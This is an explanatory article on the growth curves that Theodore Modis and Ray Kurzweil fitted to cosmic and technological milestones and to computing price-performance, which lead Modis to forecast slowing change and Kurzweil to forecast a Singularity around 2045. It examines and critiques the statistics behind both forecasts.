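# Modis and Kurzweil curves: fitting the history of technological progress to forecast superhuman machine intelligence

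## What are the Modis and Kurzweil curves, and how does one read them?

The Modis and Kurzweil curves are growth curves used to forecast how fast the world will change this century. Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil fitted them to the history of evolutionary and technological change in the early 2000s. Modis is a physicist who founded Growth Dynamics, a strategic forecasting consultancy. Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularised the idea that machine intelligence will soon surpass human intelligence.

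The curves rest on two kinds of data. The first is a milestone series, a list of dated turning points such as the first stars, the first multicellular life, the printing press, and the Internet. The curve depends on the gap between each milestone and the next, which shrinks from billions of years at the start of the list to decades at the end. Modis distilled 28 "canonical milestones" from thirteen such lists, and Kurzweil used the same data in his book, according to Modis (2024) in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. The second kind of data tracks computing machines. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, measured as the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy.

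Modis forecast that the pace of change would peak in the 1990s and then fall, so that turning points on the scale of the Internet would come further and further apart. Kurzweil forecast that the pace would keep rising, with human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and a transformation he calls the Singularity around 2045.

"Human-level" here has Kurzweil's meaning, an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him. "Superhuman" is anything beyond that, up to the billionfold multiplication of intelligence that he expects by 2045 through a merger of people and machines. Neither Modis nor Kurzweil has a data series that measures intelligence. Modis's vertical axis shows amounts of change in arbitrary units. Kurzweil's shows calculations per second, which he relates to intelligence using an estimate of the brain's computing capacity, about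 10^16 calculations per second in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. A machine could reach that speed and still lack a person's abilities.

### Five curves and what drives them

An **exponential curve** grows by a constant percentage per unit of time:

X(t) = X₀ e^(at)

Growth is exponential when its rate is proportional to the size already reached (dX/dt = aX). In the simple model of computing in Kurzweil's appendix, the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and computers add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself.

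A **double exponential** is an exponential whose percentage rate also grows exponentially:

X(t) = X₀ exp(b e^(ct))

Kurzweil gets faster-than-exponential growth by also assuming that the money and effort going into computing grow exponentially. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to computer power times those resources. His evidence is that the doubling time of price-performance fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001.

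The **logistic curve**, or S-curve, has a ceiling M:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) states that the rate of logistic growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. The standard example is a population of rabbits in a fenced field. It grows slowly at first because there are few rabbits to breed, and slowly at the end because there is little grass left to feed more. It grows fastest in between, at the inflection point t₀, when the curve reaches half its ceiling.

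The **logistic life cycle** is the rate at which a logistic curve grows, and it is bell-shaped:

X′(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

The curve peaks at x₀ with a height of Mα/4. Modis fits it to the change that each milestone brings, where x is the number of the milestone. He expects a bell by analogy with entropy, which is roughly the disorder of a system. Coffee is easy to describe when the cream is floating on top or fully mixed in, and it is most complicated midway through the stirring, when disorder is growing fastest. The analogy makes a bell plausible, but the date of the peak has to come from the fit. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, refitted the bell to human history alone, with AI as the latest milestone, and still placed the present at the peak.

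A **hyperbolic curve** grows faster than any of these as it nears a particular date T*:

y(t) = C / (T* − t)

The curve follows the equation dy/dt = y²/C. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of "big history" who re-analysed Modis's milestones, explains that when the rate of development (y) doubles, its acceleration quadruples (Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*). The percentage growth rate of y is therefore proportional to y. Models of early population growth have this feature because more people make more inventions, which in turn feed more people.

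### Why the curves are easy to confuse

The table shows four made-up curves that all start at 1 and initially grow by 1 percent a year. The logistic has a ceiling of 10, and the hyperbola has T* at year 100.

| Year | Logistic: 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/90)) | Exponential: e^(0.01t) | Double exponential: exp(e^(0.01t) − 1) | Hyperbola: 100/(100 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
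| 20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 80 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 99 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 200 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |
| 400 | 9.04 | 54.6 | 1.9 × 10^23 | no value |

After twenty years the highest curve is less than 3 percent above the lowest, and few historical series are accurate enough to tell such curves apart. The hyperbola is the first to become distinguishable. The exponential and the logistic stay close for much longer, which is why so much of the dispute between Modis and Kurzweil is about those two curves. Modis calculates that if an exponential and a logistic share the same early growth, the exponential is 15 percent above the logistic when the logistic reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, and twice as high when the logistic reaches its midpoint. A process that will eventually level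 off can therefore look exponential while it still has a sevenfold increase ahead of it.

The table also shows that only the hyperbola becomes infinite at a finite date, because its doubling times shrink fast enough. It takes 50 years to go from 1 to 2, then 25 years to reach 4, then 12.5 years to reach 8, and all its doublings, however many, fit inside 100 years. The exponential takes 69 years for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings take forever. The double exponential is easy to mistake for the hyperbola because its doublings also get shorter. But in the long run they shrink only like the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of those fractions has no upper limit, so the double exponential becomes enormous but is still finite on every date.

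### Reading the plots

On linear axes, equal distances represent equal amounts, so anything that grows by large factors looks flat for most of its history and then shoots up, whatever its formula. A semi-logarithmic plot keeps time linear but makes equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential X₀e^(at) becomes a straight line on this plot because its logarithm is a constant plus a multiple of t. A double-logarithmic plot uses a logarithmic scale on both axes. A hyperbola C/(T* − t) becomes a straight line there if the horizontal axis shows the years remaining before T*, because its logarithm is log C minus log(T* − t).

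| Curve | Linear plot | Semi-logarithmic plot | Double-logarithmic plot, by years before an end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | flat, then steep | straight line | level near the end date, falling ever more steeply further back |
| Double exponential | flat, then steeper still | bends upward | level at both ends, sloping in between |
| Logistic | S-shape | straight, then bends over to a level line | much like the exponential |
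| Logistic life cycle | bell | straight rise, rounded top, straight fall | like the exponential, with a hump if the end date lies past the peak |
| Hyperbola | flat, then vertical at T* | bends upward, vertical at T* | straight line, if the end date is T* |

Modis correctly objects that an exponential has no "knee", or point where it takes off, though people often make the mistake of looking for one on linear plots. Stretching or squeezing the vertical scale moves the apparent knee to another year, and on a semi-logarithmic plot the same curve is a straight line.

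An upward bend on a semi-logarithmic plot rules out a plain exponential. Kurzweil expected his 49 machines to lie on a straight line, found that they bent upward, and concluded that computing grows as a double exponential. But a hyperbola also bends upward, so the bend alone can't distinguish the two. Korotayev used the double-logarithmic plot on the milestone series and got a straight line, which indicates a hyperbola. The weakness of that plot is that the few most recent milestones almost entirely determine the end date, T*, because moving it by thirty years makes no visible difference to a point a million years back.

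Modis plots change against the milestone's number (1, 2, 3 and so on) instead of the calendar year, because in calendar time nearly all his points would crowd against the right-hand edge. The choice of axis matters because the same pace of change can be exponential by milestone number and hyperbolic in calendar time. Suppose the gaps between milestones keep halving, from 100 years to 50 to 25. The pace then doubles at every milestone, which is exponential growth, and all the milestones fit into 200 years. With 200 years left the pace is one milestone per century, and with 100 years left it is one per half-century. At each milestone the pace equals 2 divided by the years remaining, which is the formula of a hyperbola.

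So an exponential in milestone number is a hyperbola in time, which reaches infinity at a finite date, the singularity. On the exponential Modis fitted for comparison, a new milestone arrives every six days by 2022, and change becomes infinite less than a year later. He took this as a reason to prefer the logistic life cycle, in which the gaps between milestones lengthen again after the peak.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

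In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a point where a function grows past every finite limit, as a constant divided by x does when x approaches zero. The singularity date T* of a fitted hyperbola is such a point. It is a property of the equation, so every fitted hyperbola has one, whatever the data.

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a historical event, in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He places himself in a line of earlier writers. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology seeming to approach "some essential singularity" in human affairs. I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" once machines design their own successors, and in 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the arrival of entities more intelligent than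 people. Kurzweil says that in his version growth rates "remain finite" and only look infinite to people with present-day minds. In the appendix to his book, he also derives equations in which a quantity reaches infinity in finite time, which happens when its growth rate is proportional to its size raised to a power greater than one. He sets these equations aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data match a double exponential.

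Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil accurately explains the mathematical meaning of "singularity" and then calls a milestone curve exponential when it does have such a singularity. The complaint seems fair as mathematics, but it doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecast of a historical rupture, which never depended on the curve reaching infinity. Finding a singularity date, T*, doesn't support his forecast either. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of world population and obtained a singularity date of 13 November 2026. Population left that curve in the early 1970s, and its growth has been slowing since. On Korotayev's reading, a singularity date means that the pattern must break before then, and he expects a slowdown.

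### Where logistic forecasting came from

The logistic curve, which Modis prefers, originated in population biology. Pierre-François Verhulst published it in 1838, and Raymond Pearl rediscovered it in the 1920s and applied it to human and other populations. Economists adopted it after the Second World War. Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 that hybrid corn had replaced traditional seed along similar S-curves in one American state after another, and in 1961 Edwin Mansfield did related work on twelve industrial innovations.

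J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry turned this into a forecasting tool, in a General Electric report of 1970 and a journal article of 1971. Their substitution model says that once a new product has taken a few percent of a market from an old one, it will go on to take the rest along a logistic. If f is the new product's share, then

f / (1 − f) = e^(αt + β)

so a plot of log[f/(1 − f)] against time is a straight line, and a forecaster needs only a ruler.

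Cesare Marchetti, working at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, applied the model to energy. He treated wood, coal, oil and gas as competitors for a market, "like different brands of soap". In *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975), Marchetti reports that he used American data from the 1930s to project oil's share of energy use up to 1970 to within about 1 percent. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) reported good fits in some 300 cases. They warned that the model cannot predict the introduction of a new technology, which limits how far ahead it can forecast. Their own forecasts included a fairly rapid phase-out of coal. Modis, who used these methods himself, later reported that coal had persisted at the expense of natural gas.

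Moving from market shares to the history of the universe also meant that the curve's ceiling was no longer known in advance. A market share cannot exceed 100 percent, so Fisher and Pry had to estimate only the timing and steepness. Modis had to estimate the ceiling as well, from data that by his own fit had only just reached the midpoint.

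## How did Modis turn the history of the universe into a curve?

Modis (2002) published *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. He tried to work out how much complexity each major turning point since the Big Bang had added, what law those amounts followed, and what that law implied for the future. He conceded that nobody had a satisfactory definition of complexity or a practical way to measure it, so he looked for a measure that required only dates.

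The idea came from palaeontology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould introduced the term "punctuated equilibria" in 1972 for a pattern in which living things stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. If complexity in general also grows in steps, the dates of those steps can be used to estimate how fast it grows. Scientists and teachers had already compiled many lists of such dates.

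Modis expected a logistic curve before he had collected the lists. He argued that complexity multiplies because it creates niches for more complexity, but that this must have a limit because a system with too many internal connections can no longer adapt. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls this a "complexity catastrophe". Modis had also seen a logistic in an earlier attempt, which used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice of milestones could be biased, so he looked for other people's lists to answer them.

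### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

The longest list was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year and has 47 entries. The American Museum of Natural History's list had 20 entries and the Encyclopaedia Britannica's had 16. The biochemist Paul Boyer, who won a Nobel Prize in 1997, sent Modis a list of 25. Modis dropped the last two entries because they were in the future (the final one was the disappearance of humans). Other lists came from a *Scientific American* article on the early universe by John Barrow and Joseph Silk, a 1991 symposium in Los Angeles on the history of life, several works on human origins, and two timelines on university websites. Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself, with 25 entries.

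Modis was open about the quality of his sources. Only he and Boyer had set out to identify the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The others had mostly wanted to put events in perspective for students or readers. Modis supplied the dates for Boyer's list, which had none, and the precise figures for Sagan's and the museum's entries. In his 2012 chapter, he added that the other twelve lists had heavily influenced both his own list and the dates he gave to Boyer's, and that one source was a class assignment a biology professor had posted online. Most lists covered only their compiler's speciality, so some eras got far more attention than others.

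The lists also give different dates for the same events. Their dates for the Big Bang range from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Barrow and Silk date the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to 100,000 years ago, while the University of Memphis timeline puts it at 1.7 million years ago.

The most serious gap in the outside lists is in recent history. Only Sagan's reaches into the twentieth century, and it combines modern science, global culture, weapons of mass destruction and space travel in one entry dated to the present. Modis gave this as one reason for adding his own list. The milestones he dates to 1950 and 1995 are therefore based on his judgement alone, and the forecast depends on them.

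Modis pooled the dates from all the lists, 302 by his count. (The lists printed with the paper add up to 283. The 2012 chapter refers at one point to fifteen timelines, which may explain the difference.) He then drew a histogram, which counts how many dates fall into each interval, or "bucket". With buckets of equal width, say a million years, the whole of civilisation would fall into the last one. Modis made the buckets wider the further back they lay, in logarithmic steps. He settled on this scheme after plotting the dates with buckets of various sizes, and he chose the edges so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates.

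Modis took the peak of each cluster as a canonical milestone and the spread of dates around the peak as its margin of error. Where a cluster had only one entry, as happened for the last hundred years, there was no spread, so he "arbitrarily" gave it the average error of the others.

| No. | Canonical milestone (main events) | Years before 2000 | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big Bang | 15.5 billion | 5.5 billion |
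| 2 | Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | 6 billion |
| 3 | Solar system, Earth, first life | 4 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 4 | Cells with nuclei, sex, oxygen in the air | 2.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 5 | Multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million |
| 6 | Cambrian explosion, plants on land | 430 million | 220 million |
| 7 | First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 80 million |
| 8 | Flowering plants | 130 million | 75 million |
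| 9 | Asteroid collision, first primates | 55 million | 26.5 million |
| 10 | First hominids | 28.5 million | 11.9 million |
| 11 | First orangutans | 16.6 million | 11.5 million |
| 12 | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million |
| 13 | Stone tools, first humans, speech | 2.2 million | 1.6 million |
| 14 | *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 |
| 15 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 |
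| 16 | Human DNA types differentiate | 200,000 | 94,000 |
| 17 | "Modern humans", burial of the dead | 106,000 | 70,200 |
| 18 | Rock art, protowriting | 35,800 | 16,600 |
| 19 | Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 |
| 20 | Techniques for starting fire, first cities | 11,000 | 6,093 |
| 21 | Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| 22 | Democracy, Greek city-states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 |
| 23 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 |
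| 24 | Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 |
| 25 | Industrial and political revolutions | 223 | 123 |
| 26 | Modern physics, electricity, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 |
| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, Second World War | 50 | 45 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown |

Some dates look wrong because they are averages over a cluster of events. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck about 65 million years ago in Modis's own list, but its cluster also includes later events, which lower the average to 55 million. Other researchers have since adopted the series as a standard data set, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) uses it under the name "Modis-Kurzweil time series".

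### From gaps to amounts of change

Dates alone do not show how much each milestone changed. Modis bridged the gap with a definition:

importance = change × duration

Here the duration is the number of years until the next milestone. His reasoning is that a turning point matters more if it changes more, and also if the world it creates lasts longer before the next upheaval. Rearranged, with I for importance and ΔT for the gap, the change that milestone i brings is

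ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

The formula needs a value for importance, I, but none of the lists contains one. Modis assumed that I is the same for every canonical milestone (the equal-importance assumption), which makes the change per milestone a constant divided by the gap. With the constant set to 1, the Renaissance scores 1/316, or about 0.003, and the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy scores 1/45, or about 0.022. The cluster counts as about seven times as much change as the Renaissance because its gap is about one-seventh as long.

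The assumption leads to the odd result that the DNA and transistor cluster produced about 120 million times as much change as the Big Bang, because the milestone after the Big Bang came 5.5 billion years later. So it is better to read "change per milestone" as the pace at which milestones followed one another than as the size of each change. The numbers make sense as a pace, but they measure complexity only if one accepts the definition, and there is no independent measure of complexity to check it against.

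Modis defended the assumption that his milestones were equally important by saying he had kept only the greatest events. He cited Pareto's rule, by which 20 percent of causes account for 80 percent of effects, and concluded: "Milestones of large importance are by definition milestones of comparable importance." In 2025 he still described the assumption as an approximation justified by the "utmost" importance of the milestones. But the rule implies the opposite. In a true Pareto distribution, the top fifth is as unequal as the whole, so a fifth of the greatest events would carry four-fifths of that group's importance. Events at the very top of such a ranking differ more from one another than events in the middle do.

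The assumption also let Modis put the formation of stars and the invention of the steam engine on one scale, although they belong to different sciences, and merge lists of different lengths. If one author names twice as many events as another for the same period, the events in the longer list must be less important on average, so Modis rescaled the lists so that each contributed the same total change over the same period.

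Modis plotted the amount of change at each milestone against the milestone's number instead of calendar time. On a logarithmic vertical scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line. A forecast made this way gives an amount of change for milestone 29 or 30, which Modis had to convert back into years with the same formula.

The last milestone, the Internet and the human genome, has no score because its score depends on when milestone 29 arrives. The 28 milestones therefore give only 27 data points, and the most recent covers 1950 to 1995.

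### The two fits

Modis fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped logistic life cycle to the 27 points.

| Curve | Fitted constants | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(ax + b) | a = 0.7554, b = −23.749 | 28.3 | 25 | 30% |
| Logistic life cycle | α = 0.7735, M = 0.1375, x₀ = 27.89 | 20.2 | 24 | 70% |

The slope of 0.7554 means that each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before or, equivalently, that each gap between milestones is 47 percent as long as the last. The logistic starts with almost the same slope, then bends over and peaks at milestone 27.89. Modis therefore concluded that the world was changing fastest in 1990, which is 89 percent of the way from milestone 27 (1950) to milestone 28 (1995).

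Chi-squared measures how far a curve is from the data. To calculate it, one divides each point's distance from the curve by the point's margin of error, squares the result, and adds up the squares. If the curve is right and the margins of error are accurate, the total should be near the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of fitted constants. For 25 degrees of freedom, totals between about 18 and 32 are unremarkable, and both curves pass this test.

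The confidence levels express the misfit as a probability. If the exponential were the true law, errors of the assumed size would produce a misfit of 28.3 or worse about 30 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for the logistic is 70 percent. The two figures come from separate tests and add up to 100 by coincidence, so the logistic does not have a 70 percent chance of being right. A statistician would not normally reject a curve because of a 30 percent result.

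Comparing the two curves directly gives Modis more support. An exponential is a logistic life cycle whose peak lies infinitely far ahead, so the test is whether the logistic's extra constant improves the fit by more than chance would. The constant lowers chi-squared by 8.1, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred if the margins of error are sound. In a laboratory experiment, this would be respectable evidence for a bend. But Modis warned that his chi-squared values leave out some errors, including disputes about dates and the approximation that the milestones are equally important.

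Where the 8.1 comes from also matters. Modis wrote in 2024 that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point, and that the trend starts to deviate from an exponential only after milestone 23. He offered this as reassurance that dropping the early universe, or everything before humans, would hardly alter the result. It also means that 23 of the 27 points say next to nothing about the question in dispute. The fitted constants give the following gaps for the other four:

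| From milestone | Gap in the canonical list | Gap on the exponential | Gap on the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (Renaissance) | 316 years | 276 | 210 |
| 25 (Industrial revolution) | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| 26 (Modern physics, electricity) | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| 27 (DNA, transistor, nuclear energy) | 45 | 29 | 42 |

The exponential is closer for the Renaissance and the industrial revolution, and the two curves fit modern physics about equally well. The logistic is clearly closer only for the last gap, the 45 years from 1950 to 1995. Both dates come from Modis's own list, and this is the one point whose margin of error he assigned arbitrarily. If the true margin were twice as large, the point would contribute a quarter as much to chi-squared.

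The assumption that milestones are equally important is also weakest here. Milestone 27 combines the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA, the Cold War and Sputnik. By Modis's own rule, when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs. If this milestone were about 1.6 times as important as the average one, its score would rise from 0.022 to 0.035 and fall exactly on the exponential. A factor of 1.6 seems hard to rule out for such a collection of events.

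In the 2012 chapter, Modis listed the slightly better fit and the position of the last point as reasons for preferring the logistic, but called them "weak arguments". He put more weight on what the two curves forecast.

### Turning the curves into dates

Because the constant is about 1, the gap in years after a milestone is 1 divided by that milestone's change. The logistic gives milestone 28 a change of 0.0265, so the gap before milestone 29 is 1/0.0265, or 38 years. Milestone 29 has a change of 0.0223, so milestone 30 follows 45 years later. The next two gaps are 69 and 124 years.

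In 2002 Modis counted these waits from the year 2000 and got 2038, 2083 and 2152. But the first wait, of 38 years, starts at milestone 28, which he had dated to 1995. In 2012 he counted from 1995 instead and got 2033, 2078 and 2146, the forecasts he has repeated since.

| Next milestone | Logistic: years after the previous one | Logistic date (2012) | Exponential: years after the previous one | Exponential date (2012) |
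|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 38 | 2033 | 13.4 | 2009 |
| 30 | 45 | 2078 | 6.3 | 2015 |
| 31 | 69 | 2146 | 3.0 | 2018 |
| 32 | 124 | 2270 | 1.4 | 2020 |
| 33 | 245 | 2515 | 0.7 | 2021 |

On the exponential, the waits add up to a finite total:

13.4 + 6.3 + 3.0 + 1.4 + 0.7 + … = 13.4 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 25 years

At the time, Modis counted from 2000, which would put every future milestone before about 2026, with the last ones only days apart. (Counted from 1995, the series ends around 2020.) He wrote that people who lived to 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever take place, which he considered absurd.

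That objection shows that the exponential must fail somewhere, since world-changing events can't arrive every five days, but not that it failed in 1990. Gaps of 13 years and then 6 years would have been startling but possible, and a slowdown could have set in after them. To place the turn at 1990, Modis needs the fit, which depends on the 45-year gap.

The date of the peak is also less precise than it looks. Modis reports no margin of error for the midpoint of 27.89. Milestones near the end of the list are about half a century apart, so moving the midpoint one milestone earlier would put the fastest change in the mid-1940s. Moving it one milestone later would put the fastest change around 2030, which would mean the pace of change is still rising today. Modis noted in 2012 that the date at which the exponential becomes infinite could easily be wrong by more than 20 years, given "the crudeness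 of the method". The peak of the logistic comes from the same data, and there is no reason to trust its date more.

Modis extended the curve well beyond the next few milestones. A logistic life cycle is symmetrical, so the gaps between milestones should lengthen after the peak in the same way that they shortened before it, reaching 10,800 years by milestone 37. If the first half of the curve took about 15 billion years, the second half should take about as long, and Modis concluded that the universe is roughly halfway through its life. He thought this fitted tolerably well with astronomers' estimate that the solar system has some 5 billion years left. But the formula itself is symmetrical, so any logistic curve fitted to his data points, which were all on the rising side, would have produced a mirror-image future.

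Modis also presented the work in a 2003 article, "The Limits of Complexity and Change", in the magazine *The Futurist*. According to Modis, the BBC's science series *Horizon* was interested in making a programme on the subject but found his publications "too speculative".

### A check on somebody else's milestones

A reviewer of the 2002 paper pointed Modis to a similar analysis by Richard Coren, whose book *The Evolutionary Trajectory* (1998) lists 13 "critical transitions" from the Big Bang to digital computing. Coren had chosen these events for his own purposes, so Modis could use them as a test on data he had not assembled. Modis fitted a logistic life cycle to them and got a midpoint of 12.83.

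Coren dates his twelfth event, printing, to 695 years before 2140 and his thirteenth, digital electronics, to 195 years before 2140, which puts them in 1445 and 1945. A midpoint 83 percent of the way from the first to the second falls at about 1860. Modis called this "exceptionally good agreement" with his own midpoint of 1990, given how few events Coren used, but added that the agreement must be fortuitous in view of all the errors he had not accounted for.

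The second remark is the better guide. Thirteen events give only twelve gaps, and the last of these is 500 years long, so the list can't locate a peak to within a century or so. A discrepancy of 130 years is also very large for the question that divides Modis from Kurzweil, because a peak in 1860 would mean that the pace of change had been falling since before the telephone and the aeroplane, which Modis doesn't believe. The check also didn't compare the two curves, since Modis reports a logistic fit to Coren's events but no exponential one. He couldn't calculate a chi-squared without margins of error on Coren's dates. He also mentions that when he analysed short lists one at a time, they generally agreed much less well with his result, so Coren's list is the most favourable case among several.

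### Seven smaller curves inside the large one

The points depart from both fitted curves in a pattern like a flight of stairs, because the milestones come in quick succession in some stretches and at fairly regular intervals in others. Modis drew seven small S-curves over these steps and named each after what was happening at the time. Their midpoints are the formation of stars, the appearance of multicellular life, the first upright walking and stone tools, the domestication of fire, rock art, the invention of writing and the wheel, and the steam engine.

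The large logistic curve tracks the total change that has accumulated, whereas each small one tracks the pace of change, which rises to a new level and stays there for a while. In this scheme, the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, was one event among many in a period of steady pace that lasted from about 800 million to 20 million years ago. Modis places the main acceleration of the scientific age around the time of the steam engine and has it complete by about 1900, so the pace was also steady in the twentieth century.

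Modis drew the seven curves by eye, as a guide, because the points were too few and too scattered for a proper fit. He still regarded the match as evidence of seven separate growth processes. That is a generous reading, because seven logistic curves have 21 adjustable constants and there are only 27 points to match. Some of the level stretches are also hard to find in the canonical list. After the Cambrian explosion, the next milestone took 220 million years to arrive, and after the asteroid collision it took 26.5 million, so the pace rose eightfold during a period he describes as steady.

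In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire instead divides the same history into three large phases, which began about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago and correspond to genes, brains and writing as ways of storing information. Each phase contains about six smaller transitions, and each transition runs about three times as fast as the one before. LePoire also points out that one could read Modis's accumulated curve either as the first half of a logistic curve or as the run-up to a singularity.

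The small curves add to that ambiguity. Modis expects the next step to lead downwards, along an upside-down S-curve, because the large curve has passed its midpoint. Yet in his scheme every earlier level stretch ended with another rise. The last two gaps in the list, of 50 and 45 years, fit either the top of a bell curve or a level stretch before another rise.

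## What did Kurzweil fit, and why does he expect the acceleration to continue?

Kurzweil (2005) saw no bend in the milestones. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he opens his case with four charts that plot the number of years from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. Two charts, both called "Countdown to Singularity", use his own selection of events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Another overlays fifteen lists by different compilers, and the last uses Modis's 28 canonical milestones.

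When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall along what Kurzweil calls "a reasonably straight line". The gap before the next event shrinks from two billion years after the origin of life to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. If the line slopes at 45 degrees, each gap is a fixed fraction of the time from the earlier event to the present. For example, if that fraction is one-half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by events 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Kurzweil reads the line as "continual acceleration", with biological evolution leading directly into human technology. He says that order and complexity are growing exponentially, but the charts contain only dates, and Korotayev classes the pattern as hyperbolic.

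Kurzweil argues that the line doesn't depend on his own choice of events, because the fifteen lists produce the same line. But most of the fifteen came from Modis. According to the legend, the fifteen are the thirteen lists of the 2002 paper, Coren's list, and a second list by Modis from 2003. Modis counts only twelve of them as independent. He also built the canonical milestones from these lists, so the last chart isn't independent evidence for the one before it. Korotayev found the source of the dates for Kurzweil's own events "entirely obscure" and analysed Modis's series instead.

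Kurzweil's own list differs from Modis's in the period that matters most for the forecasts. Modis has nothing between the transistor cluster of 1950 and the Internet of 1995, and this 45-year gap is his main evidence for a slowdown. Kurzweil puts the personal computer in between. Modis's formula gives the fourteen-year gap after it a value of 1/14, or 0.071, more than two and a half times the peak of his fitted bell curve. Whether change slowed after 1950 therefore depends on whether the personal computer belongs in the same class as the Renaissance, and neither Modis nor Kurzweil has a rule for deciding that.

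Kurzweil also says the rate of "paradigm shift", the replacement of one basic technical approach by another, is doubling every ten years. On that basis, the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will achieve on the order of 20,000. The arithmetic is roughly right, because a century in which the pace doubles every decade adds up to about 14,800 years of progress at the starting pace.

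The evidence for the ten-year doubling is weaker. Kurzweil points out that the telephone, invented in the late nineteenth century, took about half a century to reach significant use, while the mobile phone took about a decade in the late twentieth. Adoption thus became five times faster in roughly a hundred years, which means the adoption time halved about every 43 years. Halving every decade would have made adoption a thousand times faster over the same period. Kurzweil claims the ten-year figure only for the present, but comparing two products doesn't establish that the rate has risen that far.

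### The price of computing

The computing series measures something more definite than the milestones do, and it matters more to the forecasts. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, concludes that the 2045 date rests largely on extrapolating hardware trends.

Kurzweil sorts his 49 machines into five paradigms. The first four are the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census, the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election on CBS, and the transistor machines of the first space launches. The fifth is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to the fifth. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) described Moore's law as just the stripe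 at the right-hand edge of his chart.

Kurzweil gives a formula that he says matches the twentieth-century data. With S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it simplifies to

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential. The formula gives the following values and doubling times:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
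| 1925 | 0.0014 | 3.0 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 1975 | 11,000 | 1.6 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |

The percentage growth rate rises by about 1.2 percent a year, which makes it 3.4 times as high after a century. The bend is gentle, but it makes an enormous difference by 2023. Kurzweil also changes the unit in 2000, where his forecast begins. From then on he assumes the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he estimates is at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional kind. He equates the gain to about six years of progress.

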